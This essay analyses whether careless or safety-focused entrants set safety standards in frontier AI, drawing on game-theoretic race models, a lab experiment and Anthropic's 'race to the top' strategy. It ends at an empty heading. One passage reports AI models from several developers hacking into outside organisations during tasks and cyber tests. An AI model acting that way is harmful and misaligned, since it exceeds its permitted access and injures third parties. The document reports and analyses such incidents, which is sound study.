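# Low-Safety and Safety-Focused Entrants in Frontier AI: Which Sets the Standard?

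## Entrants, dominant developers and the cost of safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and before each release a company must decide how much safety work to do. Safety work includes testing, safeguards against misuse, security, research on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and sometimes delaying the release. How much of it a company can do without being overtaken depends partly on its competitors and how close behind they are.

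In February 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had its first Mythos-class models, which were good at breaking into software, and had to choose whether to release them widely before it had built the safeguards it wanted. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the later account of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models until June, and that the wait had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was describing his own company's sacrifice, so his account deserves some caution, but the competition was real. By October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was at most eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so on this one skill the four-month wait had used up at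 least half of its lead.

The *competitive benchmark* is the level of safety spending or delay that a developer can sustain, given what its rivals do. A leader that is three months ahead and will not accept falling behind can spend up to three months on safety work if its rival releases a model as soon as it is ready. If the rival spends two months on safety work, the leader can spend up to five. With several rivals, the one that will release earliest sets the limit, even if another does less safety work. For example, a rival that trails by ten months and does no safety work leaves the leader more time than one that trails by a month and then tests for two.

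The *dominant developer*, the company that leads the market or the capability race, has the most to lose in this situation. An *entrant* is a company that has recently begun to compete with it, or credibly could.

A company can constrain the leader before it has sold anything. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so the leader has to plan for the rivals it expects to face at the end, while seeing little of their progress. High prices or long gaps between releases make entry more attractive to anyone with enough money and computers. Some of the likeliest entrants already supply the developers they would compete with. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In its share prospectus, it warns that the big cloud providers have models of their own and might favour them on price, placement or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic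 S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A cloud provider can constrain Anthropic even without the best model, as long as it has one good enough to offer Claude's customers if Claude becomes too expensive or arrives too late.

### Safety for customers and safety for outsiders

Some safety work protects the customer. A bank that gives a model to its staff wants it to follow instructions, keep the bank's data secure and not make things up, and the bank can check much of this in a trial before it signs. Anthropic's executives often mean this when they say that safety sells. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Kate Jensen, who headed the company's Americas business, giving the customer's question as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A Salesforce manager told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they felt its model was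 more secure. A developer that skimps on this work risks losing the sale, so ordinary competition gives developers a reason to do it.

Other safety work protects people who have no part in the sale. Examples include filters that refuse help with biological weapons and tests of whether a model might escape its operators' control. A customer with no interest in weapons gains almost nothing by choosing a supplier with such a filter, and loses something whenever it blocks a harmless question. Amodei claims that Anthropic loses business because of this. According to Constantin, he said that the company's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company. If he is right, developers can lose customers by doing such work.

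An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller ignore it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several AI break-ins from the summer of 2026 that fit this description. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into the start-up Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model in August, and Google disclosed three by Gemini in September. The Meta and Google break-ins happened during tests of the models' cyber skills. The developers wanted the test results, but the harm fell on other organisations.

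Developers do bear some of the consequences. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. This gives each developer a selfish reason to avoid disasters, but the reason is weaker than it looks, because a careless company shares the damage with all the others, however careful they are.

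Vipra and Korinek (2023) suggest in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that producers may take better account of accidents and misuse when there are few of them, while competition may lead companies to release sooner and invest less in safety research. They weigh this possible advantage of concentration against the usual harms of monopoly, such as higher prices and concentrated economic power, and do not recommend leaving a monopolist unregulated.

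Some safety work protects both customers and outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that alignment covers how well a model follows its user's instructions and how well it adheres to human values. An AI agent that stays within its permissions is more useful to the customer and less dangerous to everybody else. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy) protects the developer's property as well as the public. Holding back a launch more clearly protects outsiders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed some launches in late 2026 because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. For most customers, that just means getting the product later. A company can therefore say truthfully that customers like its safety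 record and still be under pressure to cut the safety work those customers never notice.

### Competition on price and competition on time

In the product market, a rival puts pressure on the leader by offering something cheaper or better. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

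The pressure from cheaper models looks greater when measured by usage than by spending. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Presumably customers had moved much of their routine work to cheap models but kept paying a premium for hard tasks. That premium helps cover the staff and computing costs of safety work, which a cheaper rival avoids. If customers stop seeing a difference in quality, those costs become much harder to recover.

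In the capability race, a rival puts pressure on the leader by getting there first. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would give up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

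Outsiders have to take the six-week delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic's October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and it accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

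Lost time may also be harder to win back than lost sales, because developers now use their models to help build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated, WPXI reports, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. A company that gets a better model first can also start using it for research first. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it closes this loop of models helping to build better models. That is a critic's paraphrase, but if it is roughly right, a month's delay loses a company more than a month's revenue.

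Price and time are connected, because a developer that falls behind is soon selling an inferior product. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a four-month delay is long by comparison. But pressure on price and pressure on time can come from different companies. Moonshot can undercut Claude while several months behind, and OpenAI or Google could take the technical lead without cutting prices. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, which is a concern about time rather than price.

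How much an entrant matters also depends on how much time safety needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. If safety needs weeks or months, it matters a great deal whether an entrant cuts the time the leader can spend on it from five months to three. If Lifland is right, both figures are far too short, and better behaviour by one or two companies would not provide enough time.

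### The companies

In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader, put Google DeepMind second, described Anthropic as another player, and placed Meta's freely available models behind the frontier. They expected high training costs to keep the number of leading producers small. That expectation has held up reasonably well, but the lead is now less stable. TechCentral.ie reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail by only about four months on average.

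| Company | Entry | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founded 2015 | One of three companies trading the lead; still private |
| Google DeepMind | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 | One of the three; Google is also a shareholder, supplier and reseller of Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Founded 2021 | One of the three; on the stock market since 19 November 2026 |
| Meta | First LLaMA model, 2023 | Outside the leading three; develops the Muse models and has advertising income to fall back on |
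| xAI | Founded 2023 | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also rents computing capacity to Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | Founded 2023 | Chinese developer of open-weight models, behind the frontier |
| Moonshot | Founded 2023 | Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, competing on price |

These companies have financial ties as well as being rivals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, under terms that run into 2029. SpaceX therefore has a financial interest in Anthropic's growth while competing with it to develop more capable AI.

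Anthropic's position has changed most. Seven former OpenAI employees launched it in 2021, and Vox put its July 2023 valuation at $4.1 billion. It was then a *safety-differentiated entrant*, one that competes partly on a reputation for doing more safety work than others. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to prospectus figures in Hindustan Times. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, and Scripps News put its market value at around $1.3 trillion by the end of that month, after a first-day peak of $2 trillion. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

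Anthropic's new shareholders have less control than they would at most listed companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and in which the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But the founders still have to pay for chips and keep customers. Anthropic, which argues for safety-focused entry, is now one of the dominant developers that a *low-safety entrant*, one that omits much of the safety work the leader does, could undercut or overtake.

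On one view, which formal models of racing make more precise, the least careful serious entrant sets the competitive benchmark and starts a *race to the bottom*, in which rivals cut safety work in turn for fear of falling behind. Anthropic was founded on the opposite argument, that a careful developer at the frontier can start what Amodei calls a *race to the top*, in which rivals raise their safety practices because one company has shown that it can be done. Critics who remember earlier companies founded in the name of safety object that such an entrant mainly speeds up the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top".

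## The case that the least careful entrant sets the standard

A company that skips safety work saves money and time, and can use both to compete against a company that does the work. This can put pressure on even a dominant developer that sincerely wants to test its models thoroughly. If the testing raises its price or delays its release, and customers or investors move to a less careful rival, the leader's high standards will apply to models that few people use. A conscientious leader that sees this coming may cut its safety work to stay in business. Anthropic itself has stated that the weakest developers would set the pace.

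### Competing for customers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much safety work a leader can keep. Suppose the leader and an entrant have the same costs per unit sold (a million words of output, say), except that the leader spends *s* per unit on safety work that the entrant skips. Buyers will pay an extra *w* per unit for the safety and an extra *a* for the leader's other advantages, such as better answers, a familiar name or the trouble of switching. The entrant's expected penalty for skipping the work is *L* per unit, calculated as the chance of a fine or lawsuit multiplied by its size.

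The entrant can't keep selling below its ordinary costs plus L. Buyers will stay with the leader as long as its price is no more than w + a above the entrant's. So the most the leader can charge is ordinary costs plus w + a + L, and it has to cover ordinary costs plus s. It can keep its safety work only if

s ≤ w + a + L.

If s = 10, w = 3, a = 4 and L = 1, the right-hand side is 8, so the leader loses 2 on every unit at the highest price buyers will accept. It can cover the loss from its reserves for a while, or it can cut its safety spending from 10 to 8. It will presumably first cut the work that protects outsiders, because cutting work that buyers value would also lower w.

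The same limit applies if the entrant has not started selling but could do so quickly.

| Change | w | a | L | Most the leader can spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Buyers pay more for safety | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Leader's product improves | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Entrant faces a higher penalty | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Entrant catches up on quality | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

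Raising w, a or L by 2 closes the gap, but the effects differ. A higher w funds only safety that buyers can recognise. A higher a can fund any safety work, including work that nobody buys, but the leader could also keep the money as profit. Competitors also try harder to reduce a than any other term. If the entrant catches up on quality and a falls to 1, the leader can afford only half of its original safety spending.

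A higher L can also change the entrant's behaviour. At L = 3 the entrant still saves 7 by skipping the work, but once the penalty for skipping exceeds 10, doing the work is cheaper and the entrant is no longer a low-safety one. Even partial work by the entrant helps the leader, because s measures only the difference between them. If the entrant spent 4 on safety, the leader would have to make up 6 rather than 10, which it could do comfortably.

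There are reasons to expect w and L to be small. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that consumers can't directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex AI models. Buyers who can't tell how risky a product is can't pay more for a safer one. On penalties, they argue that without liability or regulation, safeguards against misuse may cost a developer more than they bring in, and they give the example of Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition.

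Askell and colleagues conclude that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than they would like, because each fears the others. The researchers treat companies as caring only about profit, an assumption they call a worst case and don't find plausible. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admit that this may be wrong. A late entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait until customers' needs and the regulations are clearer. If those benefits outweigh the benefits of being first, companies have less reason to skip safety work to move faster.

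### Competing to finish first

Safety precautions slow a company down in a race. The best-known model of this is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and then extends. In the model, several companies compete to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Each has a capability, which is how quickly it could build the system with no precautions, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the value of the technology for everyone.

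The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with the disaster. A company with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whether it or a rival wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second company divided by enmity, capped at 1.

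The formula comes from the second company's incentive to cut its own safety. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second company could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the second company, while losing would be worth half of 0.5, or 0.25, so it would cut its safety. This incentive disappears only when the leader lowers its safety to 0.2. The second company would then have to drop to 0.1 to win, and winning and losing would each be worth 0.1.

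With enmity at 0.5, the results are:

- a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and so an 80% chance of disaster
- a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a 20% chance of disaster
- a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 1, and no chance of disaster

These results depend on how close the second company is to the leader. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival and a newcomer appears 0.6 behind, willing to drop its precautions if that pays. The newcomer could overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below 0.2. Winning at that level would be worth less than 0.2 to it, while losing would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, so it holds back and the leader's safety stays at 0.8. If the newcomer appears only 0.1 behind, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, even if the newcomer is no more inclined to be reckless than the existing rival. In this model, which assumes that all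 the companies mind losing equally, a distant careless entrant does not force the leader to lower its safety. Anyone who claims that a particular low-safety company sets the standard has to show that it is close enough for a reckless win to be worth the risk.

More companies make the average race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the formula in Bova and colleagues gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two companies, 75% with three and 83% with five. They also report Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that the risk can rise when companies know more about their positions in the race, which is a problem for advocates of openness.

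### When one reckless company endangers everyone

In that race, only the winner's precautions matter. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper, instead assumes that any competitor can cause the catastrophe, so the risk depends on whichever one restricts its technology least. A company that loosens its restrictions makes its technology stronger and improves its chance of winning a prize.

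In the simplest version of this argument, a company's extra care doesn't reduce the risk at all if a rival has looser restrictions, and it makes the company more likely to lose. So the company loosens its restrictions to match the rival's. Polborn proves that in any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all the competitors impose the same restrictions, even if some fear the catastrophe much more than others. An equilibrium is a stable outcome, where nobody gains by changing course alone. Which levels of restriction are stable depends only on the competitor that values winning most relative to avoiding the catastrophe.

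The danger can be high even if nobody wants to win very much. In one of Polborn's examples, the most reckless competitor values the prize at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If having a technology that is 10% stronger makes a competitor about 1.3 times as likely to win as a single rival, two competitors produce a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the same advantage makes it about 17 times as likely to win, the chance is 42%. These figures come from the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because no one can then reduce the risk by being careful alone.

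Under the same formula, adding a third competitor with the same preferences as the first two lowers the risk slightly, from 42% to 39%, because with more rivals a small loosening of safety is less likely to decide who wins. If the newcomer instead values the prize at half of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the risk rises to 74%. In this model, the newcomer's attitude to risk matters far more than the addition of another company.

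However, Polborn assumes that all the competitors are equally capable apart from their restrictions, so he can't represent a careless company with mediocre technology, a case that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman dismiss in their race model. Which assumption is better depends on the harm. If a second-rate model can already give useful help with a weapon, its developer can undo much of the benefit of everyone else's filters. But a company far behind can't cause a harm that requires the most capable system in the world.

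### Releasing before the tests are done

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, Toulouse School of Economics working paper 1745) studies two companies that must each decide whether to release their AI now or test it first and perhaps release it later. The paper calls an early release "entry", but both companies already have a technology and no newcomer appears.

Suppose testing would certainly reveal any danger. There is a 20% chance that the technology is unsafe, and the two companies' versions are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product yields a total market profit of 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its developer 5 in damages. A company that releases alone without testing has an expected profit of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period. If the two companies could decide together, they would wait.

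But a company that releases first keeps more of the market later. Suppose it would keep 80% rather than an equal share of 50%. The technology is safe with probability 0.8, so the extra 30% is worth 0.24 on average, more than the expected loss of 0.2. Both companies therefore release early, whatever each expects the other to do. If the first company would keep only 60%, the gain is 0.08 and both wait. At 70% the gain is 0.16, and each company releases early only if it expects the other to, because companies that release together share the market and the damages, so each has an expected loss of only 0.1. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

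Higher damages can stop it. If an unsafe product cost its developer 7 rather than 5, the expected loss from releasing alone would be 0.6, or 0.3 if both released together. Even an 80% market share would no longer make an untested release worthwhile. This works the same way as raising L in the product-market example.

Companies in the model can also release products later than would maximize their joint profits. When tests are unreliable and the two technologies are very similar, a rival's release is the best safety test available, so each company would like the other to go first. A careless entrant would then give a cautious leader a reason to wait and see what happened. But this depends on a company being able to withdraw an unsafe product and stop the damage. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and learning from a large enough catastrophe is little use.

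### More rivals, and the missing decision to enter

None of these formal models includes a company deciding whether to enter. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as well as Polborn, compare races with different numbers of companies, but the number is fixed before each race starts. Choi and colleagues have two companies throughout, and the argument in Askell and colleagues is about cooperation between companies already developing AI.

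*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also compares fixed groups of companies. The companies are identical, and each chooses how much of its computing capacity to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but reduces a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures are useful for seeing how the risk changes when the companies behave differently. None of them is evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the 75% is an input that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

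For example, Gan has one of the three companies cut its research from half of its computing capacity to almost nothing. The other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same low level, the risk would fall to 6%. So one company's restraint reduces the danger, but most of it remains because of the less careful companies. If the prize is small relative to what else the companies stand to lose, the others respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

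Gan also tries raising the share of computing capacity that every company uses for safety research from 5% to 25%. The companies use part of the extra safety to go faster, increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%. A higher safety standard therefore reduces risk even if nothing limits speed, but by less than if the companies kept to their old pace.

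According to Gan's summary, *The AGI race and existential risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. This finding fits a start-up that takes staff and computing capacity from the leader better than it fits a newcomer with its own money. Gan instead gives each added company its own computing capacity.

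The models differ on whether more companies increase the risk, so the number of companies alone is a poor guide to it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the risk rises with the number of companies. In Polborn's, it is highest with two, as long as the most reckless company values the prize no more than avoiding a catastrophe. Gan finds that more companies make each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many there are. If every company adds its own danger, each may race less hard as the group grows, but the total risk still rises from one company to five in every case he calculates.

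A model of entry would have to include at least two more decisions. The newcomer would compare the cost of entry with its expected earnings, and it might be able to afford entry only by skipping safety work. The leader would set its prices and release dates partly to keep the newcomer out. The matching condition accounts for the threat of entry only crudely, because it assumes that a newcomer can appear whenever the leader's price is high enough. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a leader protected by that expense can spend more on safety than the condition allows.

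### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a race like this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. They recruited players online, paired them up, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps.

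If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after each one from then on. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 units each.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who chose it less often. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two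 riskier groups, the players would do much better if both stayed safe, but each could win the prize by going slightly faster than the other.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% risk group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk, but the rates were the same. They had also predicted that people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices, but found no sign that it did.

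The opponent's previous move did predict an Unsafe choice. In the simpler of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that one careless competitor makes the other less careful.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns after their original predictions had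 failed. A new experiment would be much more convincing if researchers predicted the effect of falling behind before running it.

An experiment like this can show how people respond to a rival when the rules and payoffs are known, but not how often companies respond the same way. A player spends about 20 minutes on the task for a bonus of a few pounds, with no board, regulator or reputation to consider and no engineers who might resign. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, while much of the concern about AI is about harm to outsiders. Every player also had exactly one rival from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition or what effect a new entrant has.

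### When the models predict no race to the bottom

A company that is far enough ahead doesn't have to match its rivals' lower safety standards. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the leader can be completely safe once its lead is as large as the enmity between the companies. American developers that are only a few months apart probably don't have that large a lead over one another, though they may have it over a careless company much further behind.

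The companies could also reduce what they lose by coming second. Under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, the winner gives a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose it gives away half, and the companies regard the loss of that money to good causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. A lead of 0.1 now supports a safety level of 0.36 rather than 0.2, and a lead of 0.28 is enough for complete safety. But their clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed it, so one newcomer that refuses can block it for everyone.

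The pressure also weakens if being first or strongest doesn't decide who wins. In the example based on Choi and colleagues, an early release stopped being worthwhile when the first company would keep only 60% of the market. In Gan's main scenario, the risk falls from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed. It falls further, to the level of the common rule, if all the companies publish their research immediately, because then none can get ahead. Chinese developers don't meet that condition just by releasing open-weight models. Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish.

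A strong enough fear of the danger can restrain everyone. According to Gan's summary, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever only if the risk is low. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities. Polborn's model likewise allows restraint when loosening the restrictions a little would add a lot of danger. But every competitor, including the least worried, has to recognise the danger.

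A reckless company doesn't always make its competitors equally reckless. Polborn notes that his result changes if a company has to pay to advance its technology, as it does when it buys more chips. Companies that care much less about winning may then choose to stay behind and be safer, though the most reckless company would still determine the danger to the world.

Finally, companies may manage to cooperate. Askell and colleagues list five things that help: trust, large gains if everyone is careful, small losses for a company that is careful when others aren't, small gains for one that cheats, and large losses for everyone if all of them cheat. A new company with no record to judge and little business to lose is harder to trust, and may have more to gain from cheating than established companies do.

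## The case that a safety-focused entrant raises the standard

On 21 October 2026 Dario Amodei argued in a post on X that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He was answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of an AI safety bill it had drafted. Calvin's complaints, which thezvi sets out with Amodei's reply, also included an in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that many of these follow from Anthropic's strategy, and he listed nine decisions that, he said, had made AI safer at a cost to Anthropic's business.

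Amodei accepts that competition also pushes safety standards down. In a 2024 interview with Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, he compared AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, although all would do better by cooperating. He hopes that one company can change those incentives for every company.

### What Anthropic claimed, and when

Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top had "always been" Anthropic's strategy. The written record suggests that it developed in stages.

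Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Its announcement described research into making large AI systems more reliable, steerable and interpretable. The pitch does not seem to have included changing how rivals behave. The founders' later recollections are mostly about what they wanted to build and what they disliked at OpenAI. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said his group felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking the dangers seriously. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were "running towards something" rather than away. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic filmed in late 2024, one of them admits they had doubted whether more AI labs would be good for the world and had long argued for setting up a nonprofit for safety research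 instead.

The first full statement of strategy, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is also mainly about research and does not use the phrase "race to the top". Anthropic wrote that a major reason it existed was that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. In a page of reading notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that the company did not discuss how its actions would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. This is nearly right, but Anthropic did suggest in one sentence that if alignment research made models more valuable, showing this might encourage other developers to invest more in safety. It also said it wanted to spread safe training methods and planned to make commitments that outsiders could check.

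By 2024 the argument was much more developed. Amodei told Perrigo he hoped Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would press competitors into making similar promises and eventually inspire binding regulation. In their conversation, the co-founders covered all the ways of influencing rivals that Anthropic's supporters rely on today.

A separate argument is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful companies at the frontier. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet". The bet could succeed through Anthropic's own conduct alone, whereas a race to the top requires other companies to become more careful.

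### Four ways to change a rival's choice

In the earlier pricing example, a rival that skips safety work saves 10 per unit but gives up the extra 3 that buyers would pay and faces an expected penalty of 1, so it is 6 better off. Anthropic's supporters describe four ways to remove that advantage.

One way a safety-focused entrant could raise the standard is by showing that a safe product can compete. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to prove in business that "a safer technology makes more money". This could work if rivals overestimate what safety work costs or underestimate what buyers will pay for it. But if the work really does cost more than buyers will pay, rivals will see from a careful company's accounts that they were right to skip it. Rivals also have to be able to tell why the careful company succeeded. One of the co-founders says that other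 companies will copy whatever makes Anthropic successful, and that this helps more when its success depends more on safety. If customers choose Claude because it writes good code, it makes sense for rivals to copy its coding ability.

A careful company can also lead customers, staff and the public to ask its rivals for the same care. Anthropic's co-founders say they often hear from customers who chose Claude because they knew it was safer. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that if responsible companies find it easier to hire, the others have to become more responsible to keep up. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the co-founders, and so has a large financial stake in the company's success.

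This kind of pressure depends on people who can see the difference between companies, care about it and can go elsewhere. Researchers probably meet those conditions better than customers. They can see what happens inside a lab, many of them worry about harm to outsiders, and rivals are usually glad to hire them. But their leaving can also make things worse. One co-founder argues that if careful people give up competing, the decisions fall to people who don't care about safety. The same could happen inside a rival if its most careful researchers all leave for Anthropic.

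A third route is to give lawmakers a template. A company writes a rule for itself, works under it for a year or two, and can then show a legislature that the rule is practical. In the pricing example, this raises the penalty for skipping safety work. It is the only route that reaches a rival that doesn't care about its reputation, and Karnofsky told Wiblin that he saw no way to get the risk low without government policy. It works only if lawmakers adopt the rule, apply it to everyone and enforce it. They also need to check whether the rule favors the company that wrote it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that it was no bad thing for companies to publish such policies, but that governments now had to act so that companies were not setting their own thresholds.

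Finally, a company can make safety work cheaper for others by publishing its research. Anthropic has done this with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei said at the CFR event that the work had no commercial value for about four years and that Anthropic published all of it. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. Karnofsky aims to find safety measures cheap enough that competitive companies will adopt them. Wiblin's summary of the interview gives the example of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Published methods help other companies only if they work on those companies' models. Even then, a safeguard that is free to copy may cost money to run and will sometimes block harmless requests.

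Together, these routes can lead the rival to do safety work even when no single one would. If published research cut the cost of that work from 10 to 6, the rival would still gain 2 by skipping it. If a law instead raised the expected penalty from 1 to 4 while the cost stayed at 10, the rival would gain 3 by skipping it. With both changes, skipping the work would lose the rival 1, so it would do the work.

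### Why the company has to be at the frontier

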